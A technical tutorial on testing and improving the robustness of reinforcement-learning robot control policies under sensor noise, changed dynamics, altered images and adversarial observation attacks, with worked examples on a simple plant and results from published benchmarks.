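For a robot with 12 motors, an existing PPO program is a reasonable choice. For one with 29, FastSAC or FlashSAC should be tried first, with PPO as a comparison that gets the same tuning effort. At the training times reported for stairs, training with ten seeds takes 40 hours with FlashSAC and 200 with PPO. If 30% of runs fail, three runs still give a 97% chance of at least one success, so an unreliable method can be acceptable in a simulator. The highest training return among ten policies may be partly luck, so the engineer should choose a policy using new test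 episodes, then measure it again on a separate set.

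## Testing a trained policy under noise, changed dynamics and changed images

New test episodes that use the training settings measure performance only under those settings. To find out how much a faulty sensor, a weak motor or a repainted wall would reduce performance, an engineer has to introduce that change and run the same policy again.

### A test procedure

1. Freeze the policy. Its parameters must stay fixed during the test, and so must the running averages that many programs use to normalise observations. Otherwise the policy can adapt without anyone noticing.
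2. Measure the nominal condition on a fixed list of starting states and random seeds. Use the same list in every later condition, so that easier starts can't explain a difference.
3. Change one component at a time, using the five-part division of shifts from the first section. A frozen policy doesn't respond to rewards, so a changed reward only requires rescoring the recorded runs.
4. Raise the severity in steps, from a level that makes no difference to one at which the policy fails. Quantities such as mass need testing in both directions.
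5. At each level, report the raw return, the relative loss and the failure rate. The relative loss is (nominal return − shifted return) / nominal return. The definition of failure, such as a fall or a dropped object, has to be fixed before the test.
6. Repeat the test with policies from several training seeds, then combine the changes that are likely to occur together.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen policies in much this way, with five training seeds, four severity levels and 20 episodes per condition. Twenty episodes are enough to detect a large drop in return but too few to show that the failure rate is low, because a policy that fails in 14% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing all 20 without a failure.

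### Why the return can hold steady and then collapse

The plant from the first section, x' = 1.1x + u, shows why one number isn't enough to measure a policy's robustness. The policy is u = −0.6(x + e), clipped to [−1, 1], where e is the sensor's error. Each episode starts at x = 1 and lasts 100 steps, and the reward at each step is −(x')². With no sensor error and the original dynamics, the return is −0.33.

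If the sensor reads 0.5 too high, the plant follows x' = 0.5x − 0.3 and settles at −0.6, where the reward is −0.36 per step. The return falls to −34.9, about a hundred times worse. However, the plant is in little danger, because the motor can still bring it back from any position within 10 of zero.

A weakening motor has the opposite effect. If the largest push is m, the plant can recover only from positions within 10 × m of zero, because at that distance the drift is 0.1 × 10 × m = m, which equals the largest push.

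| Largest push | Point of no return | Return from x = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 10 | −0.33 |
| 0.6 | 6 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −0.48 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −2.4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −100 |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | −11 million |

From x = 1 the policy never uses a push larger than 0.6, so losing 40% of the motor's strength doesn't change any of its actions. Halving the strength lowers the return by only 0.15, although it also halves the range of positions from which the policy can recover. If a gust moved the plant to 6, the policy could no longer bring it back, as it could have at full strength. The return depends only on the states the plant visits, so it collapses only once the starting point is outside the recoverable range.

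The danger shows up earlier in the failure rate if the test includes difficult starting positions. When these are spread evenly between −8 and 8, no run fails at full strength, but 37.5% fail at half strength. If every run started at x = 1, none would fail at either strength.

Relative loss is also misleading when returns are negative. When the return on the plant drops from −0.33 to −0.48, the formula gives a loss of −44%, which looks like an improvement. An engineer should therefore normalise negative returns first, as in the benchmark comparisons in the first section.

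### Noise on a running robot's sensors and motors

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than 60 tasks in which a program can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment. In one experiment, they trained PPO on HalfCheetah without noise, using three seeds, and then added zero-mean random noise during testing. The table gives the returns as Wibowo and colleagues tabulated them.

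| Noise during testing | Standard deviation | Return | Relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 5,751 | 0% |
| On observations | 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
| On observations | 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
| On actions | 0.10 | 3,790 | 34% |
| On actions | 0.15 | 3,072 | 47% |

Observation noise of 0.10 slowed the robot from about 6 metres per second to between 0.9 and 1.5, depending on how much the torque penalty reduced the reward. The return doesn't show whether the robot ran slowly throughout or ended up on its back, which is another reason to count failures.

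The policy's score fell by 4,850 points when observation noise rose from 0 to 0.10, the lowest level tested, and by only another 285 when it rose to 0.15. The policy can't cope with noise at either level, but these tests don't show how much it can tolerate. Tests at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 would have shown where the decline begins.

Gu and colleagues also trained policies with noise added to the rewards and tested them without noise. These policies scored 6,812 and 6,351, both higher than the ordinary policy. This result compares differently trained policies, and three seeds are too few to rule out chance, given how much PPO's results vary between runs.

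### Why equal noise is not equally severe

On the plant, action noise does more harm than sensor noise, the reverse of the order in the table, so neither is worse in general. The policy multiplies a sensor error by 0.6 before it reaches the motor, whereas noise on the action has its full effect. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, the average squared position settles at 0.0048 under sensor noise and 0.0133 under action noise.

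A more aggressive policy changes the order of the two figures, even with the same plant. If u = −1.1x, the policy amplifies each sensor error, and the figures become 0.0121 and 0.0100. A neural network whose output changes steeply with its input also amplifies sensor errors.

The effect of noise also depends on the units. An error of 0.10 is nearly 6 degrees for a joint angle in radians, but only 2% of a speed of 5 metres per second. Actions usually have limits too. *MSK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated bodies with muscles, adds noise to each action and then clips the result to the range from −1 to 1, so noise that would increase the force has no effect when the policy already commands full force.

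Wibowo and colleagues warn against assuming that changes with equal standard deviations are equally strong. A more useful comparison would base each severity level on the machine itself, for example on the measured error of its sensor and motor.

### Brief, random and lasting disturbances

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, also found that policies tolerated disturbed actions best. They trained policies to balance a pole on a cart using PPO, SAC and two methods that train against an adversary, RARL and RAP. They then disturbed the sensor readings, the force on the cart (the policy's action) or the pole itself, using five patterns over time.

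| Pattern | Sensor readings | Force on the cart | Force on the pole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New random value at every step | Little effect | Little effect | Steady decline |
| Constant offset from early in the episode | Sudden drop | Sudden drop, for PPO only above about 5 newtons | Large drop even at low levels |
| Pulse lasting two steps | Hardly any effect, even when very large | Sudden failure | Sudden failure |
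| Sawtooth or triangle wave | Return soon near zero | PPO coped best | Low robustness |

The table qualifies the overall ranking. All four methods coped well with random sensor noise, and a brief sensor fault did less harm than a brief force on the cart. Sensor disturbances did the most harm when they were sustained. The two adversarially trained methods weren't consistently better than PPO and SAC.

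Comparing the sizes of the disturbances can't settle the ranking either, because Glossop and colleagues measured forces in newtons and sensor errors in metres, radians and their rates of change, which have no common scale.

A constant sensor error does more harm than random errors of the same typical size, because random errors partly cancel out. On the plant, a constant error of 0.5 gives an average squared position of 0.36, while random errors give 0.12. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) reports the same difference for a robot hand policy trained with random position errors of about 1 cm. Its performance stayed above 60% when the random errors grew to 3 cm. In a syringe task, however, a large constant offset, which a badly misaligned camera could cause, made it perform worse than a policy that sensed only the hand's own joints.

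The plant shows a similar sudden drop under a constant force. If a steady wind adds d to the position at each step, the halving policy brings the plant to rest at 2d. The wind also leaves less force for recovery, so the point of no return on the downwind side moves from 10 to 10(1 − d). With d = 0.8, the plant rests at 1.6, and the point of no return is 2.0. With d = 0.85, the plant has no resting point, and its position grows without bound.

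A larger change in the dynamics doesn't always make a policy perform worse. In Glossop and colleagues' supplementary tests, PPO's tracking error on the cart-pole was 0.18 under nominal conditions, 17.3 with the physical parameters multiplied by 1.5, and 6.9 with them multiplied by 8. A longer pole falls more slowly, which may explain part of this. On a simulated quadrotor, lighter drones were harder to control than heavier ones, so a test that only added weight would have missed the harder cases.

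Their main score divides the return by the number of steps the episode lasted, which can hide early failures. A policy that earns 0.9 per step for 20 steps and then falls, ending the episode, scores the same as one that earns 0.9 per step for all 250 steps, although the failure rate would distinguish them.

In the cart-pole tests, policies trained without random noise almost always did best, even when tested with noise. Training with noise on the observations reduced the return to nearly zero, and more training steps didn't solve the problem for PPO when the noise acted on the pole. But this isn't a general rule, because in Gu and colleagues' HalfCheetah tests, returns fell less when the noise had been present during training. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the cart-pole finding and investigates how noise affects the learning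 process. Varying the machine's physical properties during training, known as domain randomisation, is covered in its own section.

### Changed images

A policy that controls a robot from camera images can fail when only the background changes, even if the background has nothing to do with the task. Suppose a policy for the plant also receives the brightness b of the wall and computes

u = −0.6x + 2b − 1.

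If b was 0.5 throughout training, the last two terms cancelled and the policy behaved exactly like the halving policy, so training did not penalize them. If someone then paints the wall and b becomes 0.8, the terms add a constant push of 0.6, and the plant settles at 1.2 instead of 0. The same can happen to a network that takes images, which has thousands of inputs like b.

*RL-ViGen* (2023) is a benchmark for this problem that covers changes in appearance, lighting, camera position, scene layout and the robot's body. One set of tests uses a simulated robot arm. The easy version changes the background, the medium version adds moving lights and a different arm colour, and the hard version also plays a video behind the robot. In the table, DrQ-v2 and CURL are methods for learning from images, while the other three are designed specifically to generalise to new images.

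| Method | Return in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DrQ-v2 | about 461 | 48 | 52 | 45 |
| CURL | about 460 | 59 | 58 | 55 |
| PIE-G | about 436 | 305 | 175 | 142 |
| SRM | about 460 | 275 | 156 | 64 |
| SGQN | about 415 | 257 | 146 | 142 |

Changing only the background cut DrQ-v2's return by about 90%, from 461 to 48. Wibowo and colleagues estimated the training values from published learning curves, averaging the last tenth of training, so these values are approximate and don't come from a matching test without changes. This hardly matters for a drop as large as DrQ-v2's, but it makes differences of a few percentage points unreliable. For example, SVEA, another method designed to generalise, appeared to gain 8% in mild new weather on a driving task, which may only reflect an imprecise training estimate.

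DrQ-v2 had already failed at the easiest level, so its nearly constant scores across the three versions aren't a sign of robustness. The harder versions changed the ranking of the methods that still worked at that level. PIE-G and SGQN ended at the same return, while SRM, which had been ahead of SGQN, fell well behind both.

Which method does best also depends on what changes. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, PIE-G succeeded in 60% of attempts under large colour changes and SGQN in 32%. When the camera moved a long way instead, PIE-G succeeded in 16% and SGQN in 51%. Testing only colour changes would therefore lead someone to choose the wrong method for a robot whose camera might move.

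The driving results show why it helps to report both raw returns and relative losses. In the hardest weather, SRM scored 45 and DrQ scored 23, because SRM had started from a much higher level. By relative loss alone, DrQ looks more robust, since it lost about 40% of its return while SRM lost about 51%.

*RL-ViGen* concludes that no existing method handles all its tasks and types of change, though nobody had tested its agents on real robots. Its algorithms date from 2023 or earlier, but newer systems have related problems. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and a written instruction to robot movements, on demonstrations of inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 95% of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity they tested, but only 33% under the strongest image blur.

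How much an image changes is a poor guide to how much the policy's performance drops. The strongest blur altered the images by only 13%, but it did more harm than a change in brightness that altered them about seven times as much and barely reduced performance. Chen and colleagues also marked the level of each disturbance they had measured on the real robot, which helps separate likely faults from extreme ones.

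### Combined changes and hidden failures

A policy that tolerates two changes separately may fail when they occur together. On the plant, a constant sensor error of 5 makes the policy settle at −6, which is poor but recoverable with a full-strength motor. A half-strength motor also works when the sensor is correct. With both faults, the policy steers towards −6, but the half-strength motor cannot bring the plant back once it passes −5.

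Chen and colleagues found that combined changes reduced performance more than any one of those changes alone in two simulated tasks, the one-legged Hopper and an arm that pushes an object. They took each combination from an earlier robotics project so that it contained changes that could plausibly occur together. They tested the strongest method trained through interaction and the strongest trained on fixed data, and both kept less than half of their nominal score on both tasks.

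Changed dynamics lowered the score most in both tasks. Delays were second on Hopper, where they lowered the score by about two thirds, because a late correction can make a balancing robot fall. For the arm, moving the target was second and lowered the score by about a quarter. These proportions depend on the chosen severity levels, so the ranking may not hold at other levels.

The number of test conditions grows quickly when changes are combined. Testing five changes at four levels each takes 20 conditions, and testing every pair of changes adds another 160. *CORE-RL* (2026) varies only observation noise and action noise, tests a policy on a dense grid of their levels, and uses the results to define where the policy may operate. These results can show whether the two kinds of noise interact, but not how the policy would handle a worn joint or a new background.

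Combined tests should track safety limits as well as task performance. In a drawer-opening task, Chen and colleagues compared two versions of PPO, both trained with varied physics. One of them, SPiDR-PPO, also penalised uncertain safety outcomes. Both reached about 99.6% on the performance measure, but SPiDR-PPO stayed within the allowed amount of joint-limit violation in 84% of episodes, while the other never did. On a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, the two highest-scoring policies survived only about a quarter of episodes when their actions were delayed.

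### When learning continues after the change

To study how well a policy recovers when it keeps learning, Wibowo and colleagues trained DQN, A2C and PPO to reach a goal on a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles. After 250 episodes they changed one component and let training continue for another 150:

- Starting state: the agent started on the right side of the grid instead of at the bottom.
- Observation: the agent's local view shifted by one cell in both directions.
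- Policy implementation: the program rounded the network's outputs before choosing an action.
- Dynamics: the obstacles began to move.
- Reward: each move cost more, while collisions and reaching the goal counted for less.

The table shows the average success rate after each change, with the shift adaptation score in brackets. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the average success before and after the change with the final success rate. It is lower when recovery is slow.

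| Changed part | DQN | A2C | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| Starting state | 55% (0.45) | 72% (0.72) | 59% (0.57) |
| Observation | 44% (0.53) | 56% (0.58) | 76% (0.73) |
| Policy implementation | 87% (0.76) | 82% (0.74) | 81% (0.78) |
| Dynamics | 80% (0.84) | 59% (0.45) | 46% (0.39) |
| Reward | 75% (0.66) | 63% (0.61) | 68% (0.54) |

The best method depended on the test and the measure used. DQN coped best with moving obstacles and worst with the shifted view, while PPO did the opposite. After the change to the policy implementation, DQN had the highest average success rate, but PPO had the highest adaptation score.

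PPO was still improving when the view shifted, and its success rate rose from 73% to 76% afterward. It did even better in runs without the shift. Each experiment of this kind needs an unchanged run for comparison, to separate the effect of the change from continued learning.

Each condition had only five runs, and many differences were small compared with the spread between runs. The agents also chose from five discrete moves, so the ranking may not hold for a robot that chooses torques.

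The results provide little evidence about immediate robustness, even for the grid. Each plotted success rate is an average over the last 50 episodes, so one new episode can change it by at most 2 percentage points. The reported immediate drops never exceed that amount, however badly the agent performed in its first episode after the change. Freezing the policies at episode 250 and running them for many episodes under each change would measure the initial drop separately from the recovery.

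## Testing and training against worst-case inputs

Random errors in different inputs mostly cancel, so testing with random noise rarely reveals how much harm errors of a given size can do. Suppose a policy adds up 17 normalised sensor readings, each multiplied by 0.1, and every reading may be off by up to 0.15. If the errors are uniformly random, the output changes with a standard deviation of 0.036. If every error has the harmful sign, the output changes by 17 × 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.255, about seven times that standard deviation. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs, reaching 18 for a robot with 111 inputs and about 290 for an Atari agent that receives 28,224 pixel values.

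The harm also builds up over the episode. On the plant with the halving policy, one reading that is 0.5 too high moves the position by 0.3, and the effect then halves at every step. Errors with the same sign add up, so a constant offset does more harm than random errors. A constant error of 0.5 holds the plant as far from zero as any sequence of errors up to 0.5 can.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues applied small adversarial changes to the images seen by DQN, A3C and TRPO agents playing four Atari games. They used the fast gradient sign method, which computes whether raising or lowering each pixel makes the agent's preferred move less likely, then shifts the pixel by ε in that direction. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others, particularly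 on three of the games. Perturbations computed for one agent often worked on another, even one trained with a different algorithm, so keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), a concurrent study, found that very small changes also fooled an A3C agent playing Pong.

An 8-bit image has brightness steps of about 0.004, so rounding would remove a change of 0.001. The attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the camera had digitised the image.

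### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formally defined the problem in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In a state-adversarial decision process, an adversary replaces the true state s with a false observation ŝ from an allowed set B(s). The policy chooses its action from ŝ, but the machine's next state and reward depend on that action and the true state s. In the continuous-control experiments, B(s) contains every observation whose normalised inputs each differ from their true values by at most ε.

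For a fixed policy, the worst-case value obeys a Bellman equation with a minimum over observations:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[ r + γ·Ṽ(s') ], where the policy chooses its action from ŝ.

When an adversary can alter the observations, finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a fixed one. In a three-state example with γ = 0.99, the policy that is best without an adversary has a value of 100 in every state, but an adversary that swaps the observations reduces it to 0. A policy that ignores its observations and flips a coin gets 50 with or without the adversary. In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but Zhang and colleagues proved that this does not always hold with such an adversary. There may also be no single memoryless policy that is best in every state.

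### What the bound is worth at γ = 0.99

They also proved a limit on how much discounted return the adversary can take away:

largest loss in any state ≤ 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D.

R is the largest absolute reward. D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions at a true state and at an allowed false observation. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of actions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

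With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of R·D is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. But discounted returns lie between −100R and 100R, so no adversary can cause a loss above 200R. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.01. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, this requires the mean action to move by less than 0.013 in every state. For a DQN, D = 1 if the preferred action changes in even one state, and the bound is then 99 times the largest possible loss.

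The bound is useless for predicting how much return most trained controllers will lose. It does suggest a training target, because a policy loses no return if its actions stay exactly the same under every allowed error.

### Penalties for sensitive policies

The penalty that Zhang and colleagues derived from this depends on how the policy chooses actions:

- For PPO, it is half the largest squared change in the mean action within B(s), divided by the policy's variance.
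- For DDPG, it is proportional to the largest change in the action itself.
- For DQN, it applies when a false observation could make another action's Q-value approach or overtake that of the action preferred in the true state. Suppose the preferred action has a value of 5.0 in the true state and 4.7 at some allowed observation, where another action has 4.9. The penalty is then 0.2.

Each penalty requires a search for the worst observation. One approach is gradient ascent, with random noise added because the gradient of PPO's penalty is zero at the true observation. Another is convex relaxation, which computes an upper limit on how much the network's output can change within B(s). Training reduces this limit, and the limit can also guarantee that certain actions won't change.

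The table gives average returns. For PPO and DDPG, "attacked" means the lowest average return across five attacks, and the penalty uses the noisy gradient search. For DQN, "attacked" means the average return under a gradient attack, and the penalty uses the relaxation.

| Method and task | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Penalised, clean | Penalised, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
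| PPO, Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 3,302 | 606 | 3,068 | 1,609 |
| DDPG, Ant | 1,487 | 142 | 2,186 | 2,007 |
| DQN, Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| DQN, Freeway | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

On Pong, the relaxation certified that no allowed change to the input could alter any action in the test episodes, which also guaranteed the return. On RoadRunner, a more complicated game, it certified only 47.5% of actions.

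Simply attacking PPO during training worked much worse. When a critic-based attack disturbed half of the training steps, the clean return was 174 on Hopper and −11 on Walker2d, so the agents had hardly learned the task.

A less sensitive policy isn't always safer. Under a constant sensor error e, the rule u = −kx makes the plant settle at a distance of k·e/(k − 0.1) from zero. Lowering k from 0.6 to 0.2 makes the push a third as sensitive, but the distance grows from 1.2e to 2e because the controller also corrects real deviations more weakly.

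### Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

Early attacks on continuous control looked for the observation that changed the current action most, or that led to the action with the lowest Q-value. These attacks depended on a good critic or ignored later steps. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead trained the adversary with PPO, treating the frozen policy as part of the environment. The adversary receives the true state, outputs a change to the observation, clipped to the allowed range, and earns −r whenever the policy earns r. Training it doesn't require the policy's weights or gradients, but does require running the policy many times.

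The table compares attacks on ordinary PPO agents over 50 episodes. Robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack, first trains a separate critic for the frozen policy.

| Task | ε | Clean | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
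| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |

Random noise reduced the Ant agent's return by 7%. The Robust Sarsa attack nearly stopped the robot, and the learned adversary made it move in the wrong direction. Even these results may overstate the agent's robustness, because a stronger adversary could exist. A high return under attack may only mean that the search failed to find a strong adversary.

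### Training against a learned adversary

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) repeatedly updates the adversary with the policy fixed, then the policy with the adversary fixed. A fixed adversary can make different true states look the same, so earlier observations can help the policy tell them apart. In a small grid world, an adversary repeatedly drove a memoryless agent into a trap, but a controller with eight memory states reached nearly the best return. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried an LSTM, a network with memory, on the simulated robots.

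Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return across six types of attack, for the agent with median robustness out of 21.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| PPO with smoothness penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
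| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Memory alone gave little protection. On Ant, which has 111 inputs, the smoothness penalty helped much more than the adversary did, but combining them worked best on every task. The penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input, while training against the adversary teaches the policy to avoid situations where a small sensing error does a lot of damage. On Hopper, even the best agent lost nearly half its clean return.

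### Worst-case values and off-policy training

Alternating training roughly doubles the number of environment steps, because the adversary needs its own data. WocaR-RL, a 2022 method, instead trains an extra critic on the worst-case Bellman equation and mixes its values with the ordinary ones. It finds the worst observation by convex relaxation and gradient steps inside the network, so it needs no extra environment steps.

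Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, also removed the separate adversary runs, but for SAC. Their argument is that the adversary's value is the agent's value with the sign reversed. SAC's critic can therefore rate a false observation directly, by giving the value V(s, ŝ) of the actions that the policy would choose after seeing ŝ in state s. The adversary then draws false observations with probability

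ν(ŝ | s) ∝ p(ŝ | s) · exp( −V(s, ŝ)/β ),

where p is uniform over B(s) and β sets how strongly the adversary prefers harmful observations. If one observation leads to a value of 8 and another to 10, the adversary picks the first 88% of the time with β = 1 and 55% of the time with β = 10. The method is called virtual alternative training (VALT). VALT-SOFT trains a network to produce this distribution. VALT-EPS uses the worst observation that a gradient search can find with a fixed probability, and a random one otherwise.

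The cells again give clean and lowest attacked returns, here under eight attacks.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 6,583 / −1,953 | 10,985 / −51 |
| SAC with smoothness penalty | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,790 / 68 | 6,350 / 2,026 |
| SAC against a PPO adversary | 3,359 / 3,198 | 3,493 / 1,343 | 6,351 / −354 | 7,487 / 1,823 |
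| VALT-EPS | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 6,027 / 4,647 |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 6,719 / 2,757 | 5,881 / 3,584 |

VALT clearly helped on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Walker2d, the simple penalty did slightly better than VALT-SOFT, but the difference is small compared with the variation between episodes. SAC without any defence kept 93% of its return on Hopper. PPO with a smoothness penalty was more robust than VALT on Ant, with an attacked return of 3,196, but it trained for 10 million steps instead of 3 million. WocaR-RL's results with PPO varied even more, from an attacked return of 3,791 on Walker2d to −637 on Ant.

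On Ant and HalfCheetah, the most damaging attack on VALT-EPS followed the gradient of the agent's own critic. An outside attacker may not have this critic, because the deployed controller needs only the actor, but whoever tests the policy does have it and should include this attack in the tests.

### When the attack makes learning impossible

VALT-SOFT failed on Ant when every training observation was perturbed, because the agent became too pessimistic. An equal mix of clean and perturbed observations generally worked. The plant illustrates the underlying problem. If the sensor error can be as large as 10, the adversary can make the sensor read 0 at every position from which recovery is possible. Without information about where it started, the policy can't determine which way to push, so it can't learn anything useful from its rewards.

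Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to adjust the size of the attack in each state so that the task remains solvable. An attack is allowed only if a policy adapted to it could still achieve

Q(attacked) ≥ Q(worst) + α · [ Q(nominal) − Q(worst) ].

Q(worst) is the best achievable value under the strongest attack in the original range, and α is the share of the gap between Q(worst) and the nominal value that must be preserved. If the nominal value is 100, the worst is 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave an achievable value of at least 68. A robot on open ground could still achieve this with badly disturbed sensors, but on a narrow bridge only small errors would be allowed.

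Computing these values exactly would require the best policy for every possible attack. Schott and colleagues therefore use a slowly updated copy of the current policy and train critics to predict its return for different attack sizes. At each step, they check 40 sizes, each 25% smaller than the last, and find the largest that meets the condition. They draw the actual size from a distribution based on that limit, and occasionally pick a larger one so that the critics also learn about strong attacks. The formal condition no longer guarantees anything about the trained network, because the values are estimates for one policy.

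They tested the method by further training a SAC agent on HalfCheetah for 30 million steps, with three seeds per setting. Agents trained with one constant attack size did well only against attacks of about that size. Drawing the size at random protected agents against a wider range of sizes, but α = 0.6 gave higher returns both without an attack and at every attack size tested. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 all worked well. The experiments covered only one robot and only observation attacks, and most of the comparison used a single gradient-based attack, so the method still needs testing against a wider set of learned adversaries.

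The attack sizes here limit the length of the whole error vector, to 0.3 in the main setting and 0.5 for the occasional stronger attacks. They aren't comparable with ε in the earlier tables, which limits the error in each input separately. For example, an error of 0.15 in each of HalfCheetah's 17 inputs has a length of 0.62.

### Opponents that win without playing well

An attacker may also be able to influence a policy's observations without access to its sensors. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) tested this in two-player games between simulated robots. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps against older versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained with PPO for just 20 million steps against a victim whose policy was fixed, and could affect the victim only by moving its own body.

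In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in a contorted position and won 86% of the time, often without touching the runner.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues fixed the runner's reading of the opponent's position at a typical starting value. This masked runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of the time, but the runner won 99% of its games against the unchanged adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning mainly by influencing what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it.

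In this game, blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so unusual behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the victims. In a penalty shootout, such opponents won 30% to 50% of games, so those victims were also weak against observations that nobody had optimised. In sumo wrestling, adversaries did much better against humanoids than against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the number of inputs the opponent controls, 24 for humanoids and 15 for four-legged robots. But four-legged robots are also harder to knock over, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the inputs.

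Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A new adversary trained against the improved runner then won at least as often as the first had originally. It won by tripping the runner, so unlike the first adversary, it needed physical contact.

### Are these adversaries realistic?

The adversary in the state-adversarial process is implausibly powerful for most machines. It knows the true state and chooses a new error for every sensor at every step. Someone who can rewrite all the readings of a robot arm behind a fence can probably send commands to its motors too. Natural sensor faults aren't chosen to exploit the policy's weaknesses, so the returns under attack in the tables poorly predict performance with a worn or badly calibrated sensor.

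Gleave and colleagues answer part of this objection, because their adversary obeys the same physics as the victim. Their threat model fits a machine that shares its surroundings with people or vehicles that gain from its failure. It fits a warehouse robot less well, because they studied zero-sum games. The attacker also needs a frozen copy of the policy or long access to it. An attack that needed 20 million steps on a single real machine would take more than 11 days at 20 actions a second.

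Worst-case training can also lower average return when attacks are rare. Suppose each attack lasts for a whole episode. On HalfCheetah, SAC earned 10,985 without an attack and −51 with one, while VALT-EPS earned 6,027 and 4,647. VALT-EPS therefore has the higher average return only if attacks occur in more than 51% of episodes. On Walker2d, the smoothness penalty reduced clean return by only 26 points and would raise average return if attacks occurred in more than about 0.5% of episodes. Return may understate the harm of a fall, which would make robustness worth more than this calculation suggests.

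Even if a machine has no hostile users, I would still run a learned adversary against its policy before deployment to search for failures. The engineer can measure each sensor's error range and restrict the adversary to plausible patterns, such as a constant offset or a slow drift. If an error that the sensors could produce makes the robot fall, the objection no longer applies to that failure. An adversary can also push the robot's body during training, which is one way to prepare a policy for a machine that differs from its simulator.

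## Training policies for machines that differ from the simulator

A dynamics mismatch exists when the real machine responds to actions differently from the simulator in which the policy trained. The payload may be heavier, the floor more slippery or the motors slower. Let ξ stand for these physical properties and J(π, ξ) for the expected return of policy π on a machine that has them. Ordinary training maximises J(π, ξ₀) for one nominal value ξ₀. Engineers have three main ways to prepare a policy for other values:

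- Domain randomisation draws ξ from a distribution during training and maximises the average return, E[J(π, ξ)].
- Robust training states a set U of possible machines and maximises the return on the worst of them, min J(π, ξ) over all ξ in U.
- History-based adaptation also feeds the policy its recent observations and actions, so that it can infer ξ while running and act differently on different machines.

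### The average machine and the worst machine

Suppose the plant's factor is 1.1 on nine machines out of ten and 1.7 on the tenth. The policy is u = −kx, and each run starts at x = 0.5, where the limit on the push has no effect. Each step multiplies x by (factor − k). The halving policy (k = 0.6) loses control of the tenth machine, where x grows by 10% a step. The table gives the returns of three better gains.

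| Gain k | Best for | Factor 1.1 | Factor 1.7 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | The nominal machine | 0 | −0.141 | −0.014 |
| 1.2 | The average | −0.003 | −0.083 | −0.011 |
| 1.4 | The worst machine | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 |

The gain that is best on average stays near 1.1 because most machines have a factor of 1.1. The worst-case gain lies halfway between the two factors, and it would stay there even if only one machine in a million had the factor 1.7. This gain makes every nominal machine overshoot zero to protect the rare one, which is sensible if a failure would injure someone but wasteful if it would only slow production.

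### Choosing the ranges

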